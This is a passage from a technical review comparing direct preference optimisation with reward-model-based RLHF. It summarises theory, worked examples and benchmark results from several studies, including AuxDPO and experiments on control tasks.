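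If the reward model is too weak but the policy is not, DPO reaches the optimum while the reward-model route optimises the wrong reward. This could happen when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in an experiment in the original DPO paper, where PPO used a reward model built on GPT-2 Large.

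When both networks are too weak, the two routes again perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can encode, because both then fit the same function to the same data. Online DPO can outperform both in this case because it fits the comparisons most relevant to the current policy. If one network can represent more rewards than the other, the more flexible one doesn't always give the better policy, because fitting the win probabilities more closely can make the policy worse.

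Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The reward-model route did better when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, even if the policy was weak too, though they attribute its lead in that last case to a particularly weak reward model. With neither weakened, the reward-model route pulled ahead as they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4 times their original size, because online DPO's update approximates the true objective less well when rewards are large.

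These results match the theory, but the two routes didn't learn from the same comparisons. In the tests with a strong reward model, the reward-model route used the true reward. In the tests with a weak one, the reward model learned from stored comparisons. Online DPO, as Shi and colleagues define it, also gets true preferences on newly generated pairs, and some of online DPO's lead could come from those labels.

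### How DPO can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how much damage a weak policy can do. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward is

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\Pi}\;\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true win probability}\,\|\,\text{win probability under }r\big),$$

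where 𝓡_Π is the set of rewards that the policy can encode and *n* counts how often judges compared each pair. This is the same kind of closest fit as Pukdee and colleagues found for reward models. If the true reward lies outside the set, the answer depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives all three the same probability. The table shows the example worked out with β = 1.

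| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Best policy within reach | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, the judges correctly prefer A to C 73% of the time. The policy can reproduce this only by raising the probability of A and lowering that of B. It therefore favours A over B, even though B is the best response, and earns less reward than it did before training. Neither noise nor poor coverage causes this failure, because every label follows the Bradley-Terry model and the reference policy produces each response a third of the time. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn all three rewards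 from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then find the policy in the last row.

The reversal happens only when some pairs are much more common than others. If the developer drew both responses from the reference policy, every pair would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction, though not far enough.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The loss for one comparison becomes

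$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big).$$

The offsets absorb the parts of the true reward that the policy can't express. To stop them from absorbing the rest of the reward, AuxDPO requires the average of δ(y)∇log π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses to be zero. Adding such offsets to the reward would not change which way the policy should move from its starting point.

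In the example, this condition forces A and B to have the same offset. The offsets can raise both above C, but they can't produce B's lead over A, so that lead has to come from the policy. AuxDPO then reaches an average reward of 2.20 whatever the mix of pairs. This is still below the achievable 2.42, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

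Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on other MMLU-Pro questions, with right answers as winners and wrong answers as losers. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the test questions correctly. DPOP in the table is another variant of DPO.

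| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

The gains over DPO are large, but the theory may not explain them. UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 comparisons give about 120,000 offsets, while the condition on them has one equation for each of the policy's 8 billion weights. In general, only offsets of zero satisfy that many equations, and AuxDPO would then be the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the exact condition with a penalty within each batch, and they keep the offsets from shrinking to zero. The improvement could come from this extra flexibility in fitting individual labels. They also didn't compare AuxDPO with the reward-model route, so it's unclear whether AuxDPO performs as well.

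### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so a difference in capacity is a less obvious explanation for a gap between the two routes. The data-processing inequality implies that a reward model can't contain more information about judges' preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the new responses it labels can't add any.

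Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and the developer optimises both exactly. They then ran an experiment designed to match those conditions. Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, and the reward model and the DPO policy started from the same weights and learned from the same human comparisons.

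Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss to update the policy in both routes, with the same settings and number of training steps. In the reward-model route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as winner and loser. With GPT-4o as judge, this route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried. Because its updates used only winners and losers, the lead can't come from the sizes of the reward model's scores.

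Neither more training nor the number of generated examples explains the gap. A second pass of DPO over the stored comparisons didn't close it, and when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the prompts on which the policy generated summaries, the win rate barely changed.

They favour the explanation that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a reward model may learn it from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then need only search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

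If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. In one test, the summaries were two words long, and the reward-model route added about 1 point to DPO's win rate. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. A reward model would need to encode that summary to score others accurately, and a policy that encoded it could reproduce it. The reward-model route gave no improvement in this test.

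Both results fit the prediction, but there are other possible explanations. In two-word summaries, 25 samples can't differ much. With ROUGE-L, the reward model wasn't given the human summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

### What an implicit reward learns

Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward did. Accuracy fell when they replaced the single score with a sum of token log-probabilities, and fell further when they added the reference policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty of writing good answers can't explain this difference in accuracy.

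An implicit reward can provably put every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^{δ/β}. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one may still write a correct answer only once in 45 million attempts.

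To test this, they trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, and a separate reward model did so in 98.0%, but the policy behind the implicit reward didn't generate a single correct route.

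Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each reward responds to particular words. A reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, so raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. Suppose training teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" and changes only the output layer. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" then move by the same amount, so the model doesn't learn which of those two is better. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if it represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly.

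Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on eight fixed responses, four agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and both learned to prefer agreement perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only 2% accurate. Accuracy that far below 50% means training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

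The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy for six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
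| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards are therefore not always worse. They did 10 points better than separate reward models when training moved from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Their results also don't rule out Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the gap between policies. A policy has to write good answers as well as rank them, and difficulty in writing could limit DPO's performance even when its implicit reward is accurate. Shi and colleagues offer another possible explanation, a finite-sample argument that the policy must also learn a value function.

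### Fresh responses and the reward model

Most comparisons of the two routes change several things at once. The reward-model route fits a separate model and trains the policy on responses the policy has just written, while ordinary DPO trains it on stored responses. Two studies from 2024, both on models that are now old, show how much these differences matter.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

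Better reward models helped PPO less than their test results would suggest. With the same training data, a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose better responses than a 13-billion-parameter one in best-of-*N* sampling, raising the average score from 56.9 to 61.1. When PPO used the larger model, the policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although its school mathematics score rose from 53 to 58.

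*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) includes a useful intermediate method, iterative DPO. In each of several rounds, the policy generates new responses, a reward model picks winners and losers, and DPO trains the policy on them. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on SafeRLHF. Reward models not used in training provided the scores, and the helpfulness figures are relative to an earlier published model.

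| Method | Training responses | Dialogue score | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | New, ranked by a reward model | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | New, scored by a reward model | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 |

On dialogue, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, it matched PPO's safety but not its helpfulness. DPO's helpfulness was low there because the researchers had removed the pairs in which both answers were safe, the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. When they kept these pairs and removed only those with two unsafe answers, DPO's helpfulness was +2.46, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO from the same starting policy reached a helpfulness of +4.47, with 99.6% of its answers safe.

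New responses also let the developer notice when the policy drifts. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that never produces B can minimise the loss while giving 90% of its probability to a third response that no judge has seen. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample that response, and the KL penalty would discourage it if the reference policy rarely produced it.

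Iterative DPO still adds the reward model and the new responses together. Swamy and colleagues help separate their effects by using different rewards to select the best of the same *N* responses. Selecting with the separate reward model gave better responses than selecting with DPO's implicit reward, so the reward model contributes something beyond access to new text.

But a reward model's labels alone don't seem to be enough. In another test, all the stored pairs came from the starting policy, and GPT-4o chose the winners. Training that starting policy on new responses ranked by a reward model then did only about as well as ordinary DPO. Results improved when training continued from the DPO policy, using responses that the DPO policy had written. This suggests that much of the gain comes from labelling responses that the stored data don't cover. It also fits poorly with Swamy and colleagues'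 preferred explanation, under which learning a simple reward first should have helped from the starting policy too.

### The same comparisons on control tasks

Yu also gave both routes the same comparisons on the control tasks described earlier, and both routes collected new runs during training. Yu wrote down the tests and decision rules for the main claims before running them and used ten random seeds for each.

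The direct method turned the comparisons into advantages. The other method used the Bradley-Terry loss on sums of rewards to fit a reward for each state and action, then trained with PPO. "With critic" refers to the network described earlier that predicts a winner from the two positions alone.

| Task | Direct | Direct, with critic | Reward model and PPO | Comparisons the reward model explained |
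|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

Yu judges the two routes comparable overall, but the reward model significantly worse on LunarLander. Results varied widely between seeds on the other tasks. On a fifth task, where an agent must find a key and open a door, both routes succeeded almost every time and learned at about the same speed.

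LunarLander resembles Shi and colleagues' case of a reward model that is too weak, because a sum of per-step rewards explained only 70% of the verdicts and PPO was therefore optimising a poor substitute for the goal. Yu therefore recommends checking how many comparisons a reward model explains before training on it. In language-model training, the direct route is more likely to be at a disadvantage, because a reward model scores the whole response while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

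A reward model that explains the comparisons may still be a poor training signal. On HalfCheetah, the fitted reward model explained 99% of them, but the policy trained on it scored about half as much as PPO with the true rewards. Both runs used PPO with a value function, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason that methods trained on comparisons fall short on this task. The fitted rewards may have been in the right order but the wrong sizes, or they may have changed too much as Yu kept refitting the model during training. On LunarLander, by contrast, the direct method beat PPO with the true rewards in a longer run, 262 to 235.

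Yu also tested how many comparisons the direct method needs. The full budget covers every pair among eight runs at every step. The table shows the share of the final score that remained with fewer comparisons.

| Comparisons made | Share of full budget | LunarLander | LunarLander, with critic | HalfCheetah | HalfCheetah, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, every tenth step | 10% | 102% | 102% | 99% | 77% |
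| One opponent per run, every step | 15% | 98% | 98% | 81% | 69% |
| One opponent per run, every tenth step | 1.5% | 98% | 100% | 83% | 64% |

Without the critic, a tenth of the comparisons was enough on both tasks, as long as Yu compared all pairs of runs at a few moments. Spreading slightly more comparisons over every step worked less well on HalfCheetah. If a run is compared with only one opponent, its advantage is either 1 or −1 and depends heavily on which opponent it drew. Comparing again at each step adds little, because a run's prospects change little within ten steps.

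The critic lost much of its benefit on HalfCheetah when comparisons were scarce. With all pairs compared every tenth step, the score with the critic fell to about 1,700, still slightly above the score without it. Yu suggests that the critic had too few pairs to learn from, since the number of training passes stayed the same, but didn't test this.
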